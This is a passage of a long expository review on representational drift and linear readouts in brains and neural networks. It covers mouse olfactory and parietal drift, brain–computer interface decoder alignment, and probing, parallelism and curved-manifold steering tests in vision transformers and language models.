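Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, found a greater loss in piriform cortex, which many researchers had expected to determine the identity of a smell. They cemented probes to the skulls of six mice and followed 379 units, each judged to be a single neuron, for 32 days. Every eight days, the mice smelled each of four or eight neutral odours seven times.

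A linear classifier trained on neural activity from the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff identified 74% of the odours on day 0. By day 32 its accuracy had fallen to 33% (chance was 25%). The accuracy of classifiers trained and tested on the same day declined only modestly. The published version, *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), also reports that the activity at any given time was enough to distinguish the odours. Training on several earlier days together did not improve predictions for later days, so the neurons' past responses did not predict which neurons would be most informative on day 32.

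The researchers subtracted within-day variability and found that average responses to the same odour drifted apart by about 1.3° per day. This angle can't be used directly in the cosine formula because it measures the change in responses to one odour across days, whereas the coding direction depends on the difference between responses to two odours.

An odour's importance to the animal did not slow the drift. After a single session in which one odour was paired with a foot shock, mice tried to escape from that odour for the rest of the experiment, yet its representation still drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours. Daily exposure did slow the drift. Representations of odours that the mice smelled every day drifted at 0.4° per day, compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar odours. When daily exposure stopped, both groups drifted at about 1.0° per day.

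### Neurons that keep their tuning

Drift varies across areas and stimuli. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) cites work on mouse visual cortex in which responses to moving gratings stayed stable for weeks, while responses to natural films changed considerably.

The face patches provide some of the clearest evidence of stability. McMahon and colleagues (2014) followed individual face-selective cells in one macaque face patch for months and found that each cell's pattern of responses to a set of pictures hardly changed.

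Researchers disagree about how stable directional tuning is in motor cortex. The review *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* describes experiments on reaching monkeys in which some groups found that tuning varied from session to session, while others found much less variation with a similar design. Part of the problem is that tuning curves are sensitive to measurement noise. A preferred direction estimated from a few dozen trials will differ between two halves of the same session, so researchers need to measure that difference as a baseline before they interpret changes between days.

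More recent recordings are mostly evidence for stability. *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* measured how rats' movements related to each neuron's spikes in motor cortex and the striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. The relationship stayed stable for at least 20 days within one kind of behaviour, such as eating or exploring, but differed considerably between behaviours. *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* followed one class of output neurons in mice that had learned to reach and grasp, and found very similar activity across sessions, especially between weeks 7 and 13.

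Driscoll and colleagues suggest that areas close to sensation or movement need stability, while association areas such as parietal cortex need flexibility to learn. Piriform cortex is an exception, because its responses drift even though its input comes from the olfactory bulb, which is only one stage after the nose. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found that responses to odours in the bulb were relatively stable over months.

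### Tracking errors, behaviour and arousal

Drift and errors in tracking neurons can look alike. Suppose 100 neurons contribute equally to a readout with a d′ of 2, and the experimenter later mistakes 20 other neurons for 20 of the originals. If the substitutes' preferences are mixed, they add no signal on average to the fixed readout, and d′ falls to 1.6. A refitted readout could still reach 2 by giving them new weights. Comparing fixed and refitted readouts therefore can't distinguish drift from tracking errors.

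Schoonover and colleagues compared spike shapes to check that they had tracked the same units over time. The typical correlation between a unit's spike shapes on day 0 and day 32 was 0.97, compared with 0.31 between different units on the same day. Their best evidence is that responses to familiar and unfamiliar odours drifted at different rates in the same units during the same sessions. Losing track of the units should have affected both.

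Changes in behaviour can also look like drift. Suppose a rat's neurons are tuned differently when it eats and when it explores. If the rat explores more each week, a decoder that ignores the difference will seem to drift. *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties* cites a study that attributed most apparent changes in neurons to movements the experimenters had not restricted.

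Driscoll and colleagues fitted each neuron's activity with an encoding model that included the mouse's running, its position in the maze, the trial type and rewards. Models fitted on one day predicted activity well on neighbouring days but poorly after several weeks. Activity differed between trials on which the mice behaved differently, but this difference was small compared with the change over time. The models could not account for unmeasured behaviour, such as small movements of the face.

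Arousal usually rises and falls, so it should make responses vary around a stable average. Schoonover and colleagues instead found changes that accumulated, and they consider this enough to rule out arousal. A steady trend, such as mice gradually losing interest, would also produce accumulating changes, but it would not easily explain why responses to familiar odours drifted more slowly in the same sessions.

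These controls make a strong case for drift in both areas. A population can therefore have a good linear code every day without a fixed coding direction. The parietal results also show that stable behaviour does not require stable tuning in single neurons, because the mice needed that area for the task. The olfactory results are weaker evidence of this, since the mice may have recognised the shock odour using other areas.

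### Drift in directions the readout ignores

Drift could be harmless to a readout if it lies along directions the readout ignores, just as output-null activity in motor cortex does not move the muscles. If all drift were of this kind, a downstream neuron could keep the same weights forever. Driscoll and colleagues point out that this needs no special coordination, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to any one readout.

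Rule and colleagues tested how far this explains the parietal data. Drift lined up more with the variability between trials than with the directions that carried task information. But it overlapped with the task directions more than random drift would, so part of it must eventually degrade any fixed readout.

The drift also was not random. A single set of weights for all the days worked much better on the real data than on simulated data in which the coding direction changed at random by the same amount each day. For three of the four mice, the researchers could match the real result by confining the simulated drift to between 14 and 26 dimensions, around a fifth of those available.

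### A readout that keeps adjusting

A downstream neuron could also change its weights as its inputs change. Rule and colleagues simulated this with a simple learning rule. After each estimate y of a quantity whose true value is x, the weights change by

Δ**w** = η(x − y)**r**

where η is a small learning rate. If the estimate is too low, the weights of active neurons rise, and if it is too high, they fall. Weight changes of about 10% per day kept the position error within about 3% of that of the readout fitted to all days. On the simulated random drift, matching the performance on real data took changes of 93% per day.

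The 10% figure comes from readouts of only 100 to 200 neurons, whereas a typical cortical neuron has at least ten times as many inputs. When the researchers combined the mice's neurons into one artificial population of 1,238, less than 4% per day was enough.

The main weakness of this explanation is that the simulation supplied the mouse's true position as a teaching signal. A real neuron would need an equivalent signal, perhaps from another brain area or from the outcome of each trial. Driscoll and colleagues note that an animal could lose memories it does not practise if the readout goes too long without an update. The shock odour is hard to explain this way, because the mice learned about it in one session and kept avoiding it while its representation drifted.

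### Stable relations between patterns

The relations between patterns might stay the same even if every pattern changes. If odours A and B produce similar patterns on day 1, they might still do so on day 30, with different neurons. *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in the bulb. Over seven to nine days, the subspace containing the responses rotated, but the responses kept their arrangement relative to one another. In piriform cortex, Schoonover and colleagues found that the relations between responses to very different odours also changed, and after a month were approaching what shuffled labels would give.

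If the patterns rotate, a readout that keeps its old weights can fail even when the relations among the patterns stay stable. A downstream area would have to estimate the rotation, and could use a few known patterns as reference points.

Stable relations can also show less than they seem to. If a large population replaced each odour's pattern with a new random one, every pair of patterns would be nearly at right angles both before and after, so the table of similarities would barely change. Schaffer (2023) makes the stronger claim stated in the paper's title, *Stable geometry is inevitable in drifting neural representations*. Stable relations are more informative when some stimuli are much more alike than others.

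### Recalibrating and aligning brain–computer interfaces

A fixed decoder in an implanted interface gets worse whether the neurons have changed or the electrodes now pick up different ones, so the distinction makes little practical difference. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* notes that tiny movements between electrode and tissue can change the recorded signals within days or even hours.

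The simplest remedy is supervised recalibration, in which the user attempts known movements and the system refits the decoder. This works, but it interrupts normal use. Alignment instead keeps the decoder fixed and transforms each day's activity to match the activity the decoder was trained on.

Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, tested alignment in six monkeys that made the same reaches over periods of about 20 to 750 days. The electrodes recorded roughly 100 signals at a time from motor, premotor or somatosensory cortex, and the neurons behind those signals changed. The method has three steps:

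1. Use principal component analysis on each day's recordings to reduce them to a few dimensions, ten in the case of motor cortex.
2. Match reaches to the same target on the two days, and find the linear transformations that make the activity most strongly correlated. This is canonical correlation analysis.
3. Apply a decoder trained on the first day's reduced activity to the transformed activity from the later day.

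Before alignment, activity in one monkey's motor cortex was 38% as similar between days as within a day. After alignment, it was 93% as similar. Decoders of hand velocity worked almost as well across days as within a day, even after two years. In an example from premotor cortex, a classifier predicted which of eight targets the monkey was about to reach for. It was right on 73% of trials within a day. Across days, it was right on 54% of trials with alignment and 23% without.

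Alignment can hide changes that the fixed-weights test detects. If two neurons swapped roles, as in the earlier example, alignment would swap them back and restore the readout. It would do this whether the neurons had really exchanged their tuning or the electrodes had picked up the same neurons in a different order. Gallego and colleagues acknowledge that the method can compensate for any linear change. Their controls show that it can't compensate for nonlinear changes, and that cosine-like tuning to movement explains only part of the similarity across days.

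The same analysis also works between animals. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* found matching low-dimensional activity in different individuals, which share no neurons. Successful alignment is therefore evidence that a population goes through the same sequence of patterns, up to a linear transformation, each time the animal makes a movement, but not that any neuron has kept its tuning.

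Matching reaches by target requires the experimenter to know what the user was trying to do. *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces* (Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that avoids this by aligning the axes of the low-dimensional spaces directly. With this method, monkeys recovered good control of a cursor after severe and abrupt changes in the recordings, and it could outperform supervised recalibration. It needs some recording channels to stay unchanged, because it uses them to compute the alignment, and it can't correct nonlinear changes.

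### Long-term results in people

Interfaces implanted in people's brains still often need daily recalibration to perform well, according to *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*. Baseline firing rates can shift within minutes, which mainly calls for a new constant in the readout. The neurons' selectivity also often changes over days, and correcting for that mainly requires new weights. The paper develops a way to recalibrate during ordinary use, without asking the user to stop and attempt known movements.

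*Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the longest human data. Two participants imagined reaching towards targets over 1,106 and 871 days, and the researchers aligned the activity between every pair of days using the same kind of analysis as Gallego and colleagues. The low-dimensional activity remained stable for years. Because the comparison used alignment, this result is compatible with the drift in mouse parietal cortex, where the weights needed to change.

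A fixed decoder can also keep working for years if the signal is coarse enough. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* measured blood flow in the parietal cortex of two monkeys and decoded the direction of planned eye movements. Without retraining, the decoder's accuracy stayed above chance for more than 100 days in one monkey and more than 900 in the other. Each measurement combines many neurons, so gains and losses of tuning in individual cells could largely cancel out.

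Reports of long-term use don't show which of these methods kept the interface working. The man who spoke through his implant at home for nearly two years shows that performance can last, but we can't tell from the duration alone whether the decoder's weights stayed the same. Researchers who claim that a code is stable for years should say whether they fixed the weights, aligned the activity or refitted the decoder.

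## Applying the same tests to artificial networks

Artificial networks avoid several problems that affect brain recordings. Researchers can record and change every unit, control the noise through their choice of inputs, and rely on weights that don't drift after training. They can also decide what a network learns and repeat every test on an untrained copy.

### A network trained on digits

Bernardi and colleagues used this control over training to check the transfer measures they had applied to monkey data. They trained a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units on images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8. Its outputs were parity (odd or even) and magnitude (above 4 or not). These are two of the 35 balanced dichotomies, or ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four.

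A linear readout of the second hidden layer could make all 35 splits, with an average accuracy of 0.96. But only parity and magnitude had significant cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), which tests a readout on conditions it was not fitted to. For example, a parity readout fitted to 1, 3 and 5 against 2, 4 and 6 also had to work on 7 and 8. The parallelism score identified the same two variables. Someone who had used only ordinary probes could have concluded that the network represented 33 other properties it had not been trained on.

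One of those 33 splits is the exclusive-or of parity and magnitude, which puts 1, 3, 6 and 8 in one group. A flat square would not allow this split, so the network's code must have been distorted, like the codes in the monkeys' brains. The researchers also trained networks by trial and error on a simulated version of the monkeys' task. Results varied between runs, but a considerable fraction of the networks developed the main features of the monkeys' geometry, including an abstract format for context.

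There is weaker evidence that language models separate the same two properties. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in short sentences. In Qwen2.5-Math, a language model with extra mathematical training, the direction of increasing magnitude was at 88.8° to the direction separating odd from even numbers, but at only 68.8° to the direction separating primes from composites.

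The choice of numbers could explain part of this difference. The odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5, but the primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75. The direction between the averages for primes and composites would therefore partly reflect magnitude, even if the model encoded primality separately. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly at right angles, so testing a parity readout on numbers not used to fit it would be more informative than measuring the angle.

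### Training on many tasks

The digit network developed abstract formats for variables it had to output. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) tested whether a network would also develop them for variables it never outputs directly. Five continuous variables determined each input, but the researchers scrambled them so thoroughly that only about 4% of the input units were active at a time. A readout fitted to inputs from one half of the variables' range did much worse on inputs from the other half.

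They then trained networks on yes-or-no tasks, each of which divided the five-variable space with a randomly placed flat boundary, so the answer usually depended on several variables. In networks trained on eight tasks, a readout for a new boundary, fitted on half of the space, was more than 90% accurate on the other half. In networks trained on nine, a readout of a variable's exact value also transferred well (r² above 0.8), even though the training labels only indicated which side of a boundary each input was on.

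This happens because all ten tasks depend on the same five variables. A network could learn a separate feature for each task, but five shared directions are nearly enough. Training strengthens these directions because each one reduces the error on several tasks. When a network was trained on only one task, there was nothing to share, and its activity collapsed onto a single line.

Johnston and Fusi confirmed that overlap between tasks matters by testing tasks that had little in common. These tasks divided the space into a grid of chambers and randomly assigned each chamber to "yes" or "no". Networks trained only on grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract format, but networks trained on 15 flat-boundary tasks together with more than 45 grid tasks still did. The format also appeared with reinforcement learning and with images of chairs and simple shapes, although the images first went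 through a network already trained to recognise objects.

The results lead to a prediction about brains. If an animal learns several tasks that depend on three of a stimulus's five variables, those three should develop an abstract format. The other two should remain decodable but not become abstract.

### How coding directions become parallel

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived exact equations for how parallelism changes during training. Their simplest network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and its inputs are red and blue squares and circles. The parallelism score for shape is the cosine of the angle between the circle-to-square direction for red objects and the one for blue objects:

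parallelism = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

Here ν is the strength of the exclusive-or of shape and colour in the activity, divided by the strength of shape. The formula is the earlier one for a square with a third dimension, with ν in place of d².

The inputs and the target outputs each have their own value of ν, and training ends with

ν(final) = √(ν(inputs) × ν(targets))

Suppose shape and the exclusive-or are equally strong in the inputs, so ν is 1 and parallelism is 0 there. If the targets have a ν of 0.04, the hidden layer ends with a ν of 0.2 and a parallelism of 0.67. The targets have more weight in deeper networks, so with three hidden layers, parallelism in the last one reaches 0.84. If the targets contain no exclusive-or at all, parallelism reaches 1 regardless of the inputs.

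Parallelism can also be higher during training than at the end. When the initial weights are very small, it can come close to 1 and stay there for a long time before falling to its final value. Two researchers could therefore get different scores from the same network if they stopped training at different points.

Yang and colleagues also related parallelism to the accuracy of a transferred readout. If the noise is bell-shaped and the threshold is reset to the middle of the new condition, parallelism multiplies d′ as the cosine does when a coding direction drifts. A parallelism of 0.5 therefore halves d′.

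The researchers proved that, for two common kinds of nonlinearity in very wide networks, applying the nonlinearity never raises a positive parallelism score and generally lowers it. One of these, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), sets negative values to zero. In ReLU networks, the final score depends more on the inputs, and even ideal targets do not guarantee parallel directions.

In Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, removing the nonlinearity from the processing block just before the measured activations increased parallelism for all 18 concepts tested, such as the change from an English word to its Spanish translation. Linear readouts transferred at least as well as before for 17 of the concepts, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

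Their theory also predicts that later stages should have more parallel directions than earlier ones when the targets are more abstract than the inputs. In Majaj and colleagues' monkey recordings, the directions for whether an object was natural and whether it had limbs were more parallel in IT than in V4.

### A hidden context in language models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) adapted the kind of task that Bernardi's and Courellis's groups had used. The models received a text record of trials, in which each line gave a made-up word, the correct response ("left" or "right") and a reward of $25 or $5. The record ended with a new word, and the models had to predict the response. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct response reversed for all four words without warning.

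The researchers measured activations in 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, running 30 sessions on each. They kept sessions in which a model was reliably correct just before the switches. They counted a session as showing inference if, after the text had revealed the new rule for one word, the model's predictions for the next different word were significantly better than chance across the session's switches. Only 16.2% of sessions met this standard, and larger models met it more often.

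Context, response and outcome defined eight conditions, as in the monkey study. The table compares readouts of context in sessions with and without inference, just before and just after the new word appeared in the text.

| Measure of context | Before the word: no inference | Before the word: inference | After the word: no inference | After the word: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.728 | 0.861 |
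| CCGP | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| Parallelism score | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.468 | 0.549 |

All three measures were higher in sessions with inference, and the differences after the word appeared were largest in the later layers. But even in sessions without inference, CCGP was 0.884 before the word appeared, so an abstract format for context is not enough for inference. The model also has to combine the context with the word, and CCGP was much lower at that stage.

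Model size may account for some of the difference between sessions, because larger models showed inference more often and the significance test shuffled sessions from all 11 models together. Comparing trials within sessions avoids this problem. In sessions with inference, the geometry of context was less regular on trials the model got wrong, especially as measured by parallelism.

Zeng and Wang then used two kinds of further training to test whether geometry plays a causal role in inference. In one, they trained the models to predict responses and outcomes in sessions with different made-up words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, CCGP for context from 0.591 to 0.666, and parallelism from 0.481 to 0.638. The change in geometry could have improved inference, but the training could also have improved each separately.

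In the other, more informative experiment, the researchers removed the prediction objective and trained the models only to make the coding directions for context, response and outcome more parallel. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first trial that required inference rose from 45% to 63%. Training only the early layers this way had little effect, while training only the middle layers raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and training only the later layers raised it by 21.

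This is good evidence that the training helped, but why it helped is less certain. The researchers used the true context of each trial to calculate the directions, so the training could have strengthened the information about context as well as changing its format. They could separate these effects by training other copies to make context easier to decode without making its directions parallel. A more direct test would be to add the context direction to the activations and check whether the model switches rules.

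### Good readouts from untrained networks

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses untrained networks to show that a good probe score can mean little. In its simulation, two variables determine each input through 256 fixed random waves, and a network with random weights turns the inputs into activations. With about 100 units, a linear readout of this untrained network recovered both variables almost perfectly, matching a readout of a trained network.

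The result follows from the known fact that a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth function. Many variables can therefore be decoded linearly from a wide network even if it has learned nothing about them.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore fitted a linear encoding model in the reverse direction, predicting the activations from the variables, and measured the share of the activations' total variance it explained. In untrained networks, the share levelled off at about 0.2. In networks with 1,024 units trained to output the variables, it was 0.78, or 0.99 when the training included a strong penalty on large weights. The ordinary readout was perfect in both trained versions. The researchers expected the penalty to raise the share because reading a variable from a direction with little variance takes large weights.

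A low score can have several causes. Suppose one unit's activation equals z and another's equals z², where z is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The first unit gives a perfect readout of z. But z has a variance of 2, while z² has a variance of 2.8 and no linear relationship with z. A linear prediction from z therefore explains only 2/4.8, or 42%, of the two units' total variance, even though z alone determines both activations.

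A low score therefore rules out a code that varies mostly linearly with the chosen variables, but the network may still use those variables. It could encode them along a curve, as in this example, or rely on a direction with very little variance.

The researchers added two more tests. The spectral test takes the leading principal components of the activations, rescales them to equal variance, and measures how well the variables linearly predict them. This shows whether the variables align with the main directions of activity or only with minor ones. The transfer test, which is similar to CCGP, fits a readout to images in one visual style and tests it on images in another.

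### The three tests on vision transformers

Kutluozen and colleagues applied these tests to vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. They generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles. Each scene had four people and two animals, and the 12 variables were the horizontal position and depth of each figure. The table shows the results for DINOv3-B/16, a model trained on images without labels, and for untrained copies.

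| Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Readout of positions (R²) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Share of activation variance explained by positions | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| That share as a fraction of the maximum possible, in one style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral test, top 32 components | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Readout tested in the same style (correlation) | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Readout tested in the other style (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.23 |

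The "maximum possible" is the share of variance in the 12 largest principal components of the activity, because 12 variables cannot linearly explain more than that. It was 61% for the trained model in that style. The last two rows use activations averaged over the patches, while the others use a single summary vector for the whole image.

Training clearly adds linear structure for position, but position still accounts for less than a fifth of the variance. This is unsurprising, because a general-purpose model also has to represent colours, shapes and textures. A better-chosen penalty on the ordinary readout's weights also made the advantage of training look smaller, raising R² for the untrained copies from 0.33 to 0.66.

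The transfer correlations do not reflect differences in scale. When the researchers applied the readouts to the other style without rescaling, R² fell as low as −58.8, far worse than always guessing the average position. After they rescaled the outputs using half of the images in the new style, R² was 0.16 for transfer in one direction and 0.31 in the other. The coding directions therefore transferred in part, but the readouts needed rescaling for the new style.

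Position explained more of the variance in each of the six vision transformers tested than in its untrained copy. Within the DINOv3 family, position explained less of the variance in the largest model than in the smallest (0.169 against 0.257). Probe scores alone would not have shown this decline, because the largest model gave a better readout (R² of 0.914 against 0.855).

Photographs of celebrities gave results similar to those for the cartoons, with annotated attributes explaining 28% to 36% of the possible maximum in trained models and 7% to 11% in untrained ones. But on two standard sets of simple images, dSprites and MPI3D, the variables explained a larger share of the variance in the untrained models, even though the trained models gave better readouts. The untrained networks' activity had very few dimensions on these images, so a few variables could explain much of it. A raw share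 is therefore hard to interpret without the possible maximum and an untrained baseline.

### Steering along a curve

A curved code can also mislead someone who tries to change a model's behaviour by pushing its activations in a straight line. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Shape of Beliefs*, using a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the curve, so the researchers could read its estimates of the mean and spread directly from its output.

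As the mean of a list varied from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a smooth curve. Linear classifiers identified which of nine means a list had, with 87% to 99% accuracy depending on the layer. But a classifier trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked only for nearby pairs of means and became less accurate further along the curve. High accuracy across the whole range therefore did not mean that one direction encoded the mean.

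A quarter-circle illustrates the problem with a straight push. Suppose the angle represents the mean, from 300 at (1, 0) to 700 at (0, 1), and points closer to the centre represent a wider spread. The correct point for a mean of 500 is (0.71, 0.71). The midpoint of the straight line from 300 to 700 is (0.5, 0.5), which has the right angle but is too close to the centre. The push would therefore change the mean as intended but also widen the spread.

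Sarfati and colleagues found this effect in the model. They started from activations for a mean of 300 and added part of the difference between the averages for 300 and 700. By the time the model's estimate of the mean reached 500, its predictions were much too spread out. When they instead moved the activations along a curve fitted through the averages for the intermediate means, the estimate shifted and the standard deviation stayed near 100. Adding the difference had moved the activations in a straight line, off the curve where they normally lie, much as stimulation can push neurons into unnatural patterns.

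They also steered the model along a path calculated from the classifiers' weights instead of from the average activations. This kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500. All these experiments used lists of numbers, for which the correct mean and spread are known. Finding such a curve would be harder for a concept with no obvious numerical scale.

An independent researcher reproduced the curved geometry and the advantage of steering along it, but failed to reproduce one result about the classifiers. Sarfati and colleagues had reported that the weights for an intermediate mean, such as 350, closely matched an interpolation between the weights for 300 and 400. The match was considerably weaker in the reproduction, even with the original code. The original study had also found that the classifiers' weights occupied fewer dimensions in the last layer than in the layers just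 before it. This drop disappeared when the researcher fitted the classifiers with a different optimisation method, so the original fitting procedure was at least partly responsible for it.

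## Whether the brain evidence should lead us to expect linear concepts in language models

In several brain areas, a weighted sum of neural activity recovers variables such as an object's identity or the context of a task. To infer from this that transformers, the networks behind current language models, also represent concepts as directions, we have to assume that they share whatever makes the brain's codes linear. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

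Researchers hardly need brain evidence to conclude that language models represent some concepts linearly, because they have direct evidence. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions in language models for sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective and the latitude and longitude of places. The brain evidence doesn't support the broader claim that language models represent all concepts linearly, because not every code in the brain is linear. Many prefrontal neurons respond to combinations of variables, some neurons in the amygdala respond to one region of face space, and Shi and colleagues found that face cells change axes about 100 milliseconds into a response.

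If nobody has tested whether a particular concept has a direction in a particular model, should linear codes in the brain make us more confident that it does?

### Reasons to expect similar codes

Both systems rely on weighted sums, so if a concept has its own direction, the next stage can pick it out in one step.

Brains and language models also both reuse information. A monkey uses an object's position to look at the object, reach for it or avoid it. A language model can use the number of a noun to choose a verb, a pronoun or a determiner. Johnston and Fusi's networks developed shared directions when many tasks depended on the same few variables, so reuse could favour a shared format in both brains and language models.

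The third reason is that the codes in the brain and in language models resemble each other. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that compare language models with recordings from people. In one, a linear map from a model's activations to activity in the brain's language areas predicted the activity for words left out of the fit. In another, which used about 100 hours of natural conversation, activations from Whisper, a speech-to-text network, predicted brain activity far better than phonemes or parts of speech did.

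Nastase and colleagues say that such a fit does not show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. They argue only that both systems use a distributed, high-dimensional population code. Such a code need not have a direction for each concept. For example, if a brain and a model both arranged the days of the week in a ring, a linear map could match the two rings perfectly, although neither system would have a single direction for the day.

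Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) offer a more theoretical reason in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They assume that a few underlying variables, such as which objects are present, generate each image through a nonlinear process. A network then turns the image into activations through another nonlinear process. They cite a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024) showing that, under certain conditions, the two processes cancel out, so the activations are a linear function of the underlying variables.

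For example, in a vision transformer, the activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball roughly equal the activations for a picture of both. The effect was statistically significant across ten further examples, but adding the pictures' pixels did not work.

The theorem applies to networks that classify their inputs with a linear final step. Language models do this when they predict the next token, a word or part of one, so the theorem may apply to them. But it assumes that training finds the best possible solution and that the network has as many dimensions as there are variables. Klindt and colleagues point out that real networks probably have far fewer dimensions than variables. The theorem also describes only the activations just before the final step.

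Adding concept vectors can't be the whole code. If a network represented "a blue triangle and a red square" by adding vectors for blue, triangle, red and square, it would get the same total for "a red triangle and a blue square". Psychologists call this the binding problem.

### Reasons for doubt

Researchers mostly find linear structure because they mostly use tools that look for directions. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They list more than 30 papers that assume the hypothesis to justify a method, but only six that report counterexamples.

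This objection is fair, but linear tools can also fail. GloVe, a set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one test of analogies built from pairs like "king" and "queen", and below 30% on a larger test. In two language models, researchers found linear representations for relations between words that often appear together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. This difference depends on the training text, and we could not have predicted it from the brain evidence.

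**Laboratory tasks vary few variables.** Bernardi and colleagues tested monkeys in eight conditions, whereas a language model handles thousands of concepts in many combinations. Nastase and colleagues similarly object that results from tightly controlled experiments on language in the brain often don't carry over to natural speech. The recordings of conversations partly address this objection by showing that a population code can predict brain activity during ordinary language use, but they don't test whether a readout of one concept transfers between contexts.

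**Brains work under different constraints from language models.** Neurons are noisy, firing uses energy, and each neuron receives input from only some of the others. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) studied how the need to save energy shapes a code when firing rates can't fall below zero and a linear readout must recover the encoded variables.

Suppose a variable is equally likely to be −5, 0 or 5. One neuron could encode it by firing at 0, 5 or 10 spikes per second. Alternatively, two neurons could encode it, one firing at 5 only for the positive value and the other firing at 5 only for the negative value. The total squared firing rate, a measure of energy use, averages 41.7 for the single neuron and 16.7 for the pair. A linear readout works either way, by subtracting 5 from the single neuron's rate or one of the pair's rates from the other.

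The energy cost therefore changes what single neurons do but not whether a readout can be linear. Dorrell and colleagues assume a linear readout from the start, so their results can't explain why the brain would have one.

The other constraints have mixed effects. A unit in a transformer can draw on every coordinate of its input, which makes a linear readout easier than in a sparsely wired brain. But a transformer has almost no noise, so it can also use subtle nonlinear structure that noise would hide in a brain. Transformers also lack the drift that forces some readouts of the brain to change.

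Two features of the transformer architecture favor linear concepts. Each layer adds its output to a shared vector, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. At the end, a linear output layer turns this vector into a score for every possible next token. Neither feature has a close equivalent in the brain. If concepts in transformers are linear because of these features, someone who expected this from the brain evidence would be right by luck.

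Theories based on the output layer don't settle the question either. Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known of these theories apply only to the last layer, while probes and interventions for sentiment work best in the middle layers. The residual stream is a more plausible explanation for linear codes in the middle layers, but it makes them convenient rather than necessary.

The most important objection to relying on the brain evidence is that researchers can test language models directly. Neuroscientists often have to argue from indirect evidence, but anyone with a model's weights can fit a probe, check whether it transfers, and push the activations along the probe's direction.

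The analogy between brains and language models is also weak. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that evidence for matching representations is fragile even between independently trained artificial networks. It treats the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

### Rings in brains and language models

Head-direction cells each fire most when an animal faces a particular way, and together they work like a compass. The population's activity forms a ring, because a full turn by the animal returns the activity to where it started. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) tested whether the ring can be found without tracking the animal. Seven cells can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring rotations and reversals. The method chose an order from the neural activity alone,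 and the resulting angle roughly agreed with the tracked head direction.

Language models have rings too. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. An ideal ring of days has these coordinates:

| Day | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
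| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Two linear readouts recover the two coordinates, which give the angle and therefore the day. Neither readout is enough alone because different days can share a coordinate. For example, the horizontal readout gives the same value for Tuesday and Sunday. The population vector in motor cortex works the same way, with one readout for each component of the reach.

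A ring can easily be mistaken for a set of separate directions. If the seven days of the week lie on a ring, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so seven linear probes, one for each day, would all score perfectly. Probes for groups of days reveal more about the ring, because a line can separate neighboring days such as Saturday and Sunday from the rest, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four.

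Vector addition also reveals the ring. Going from Monday to Tuesday changes the coordinates by (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this change to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.21), whose angle is between those of Thursday and Wednesday, so the day has moved backwards. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday have a parallelism score of −0.90. Moving one day later is a rotation, so no single vector can produce it for every day.

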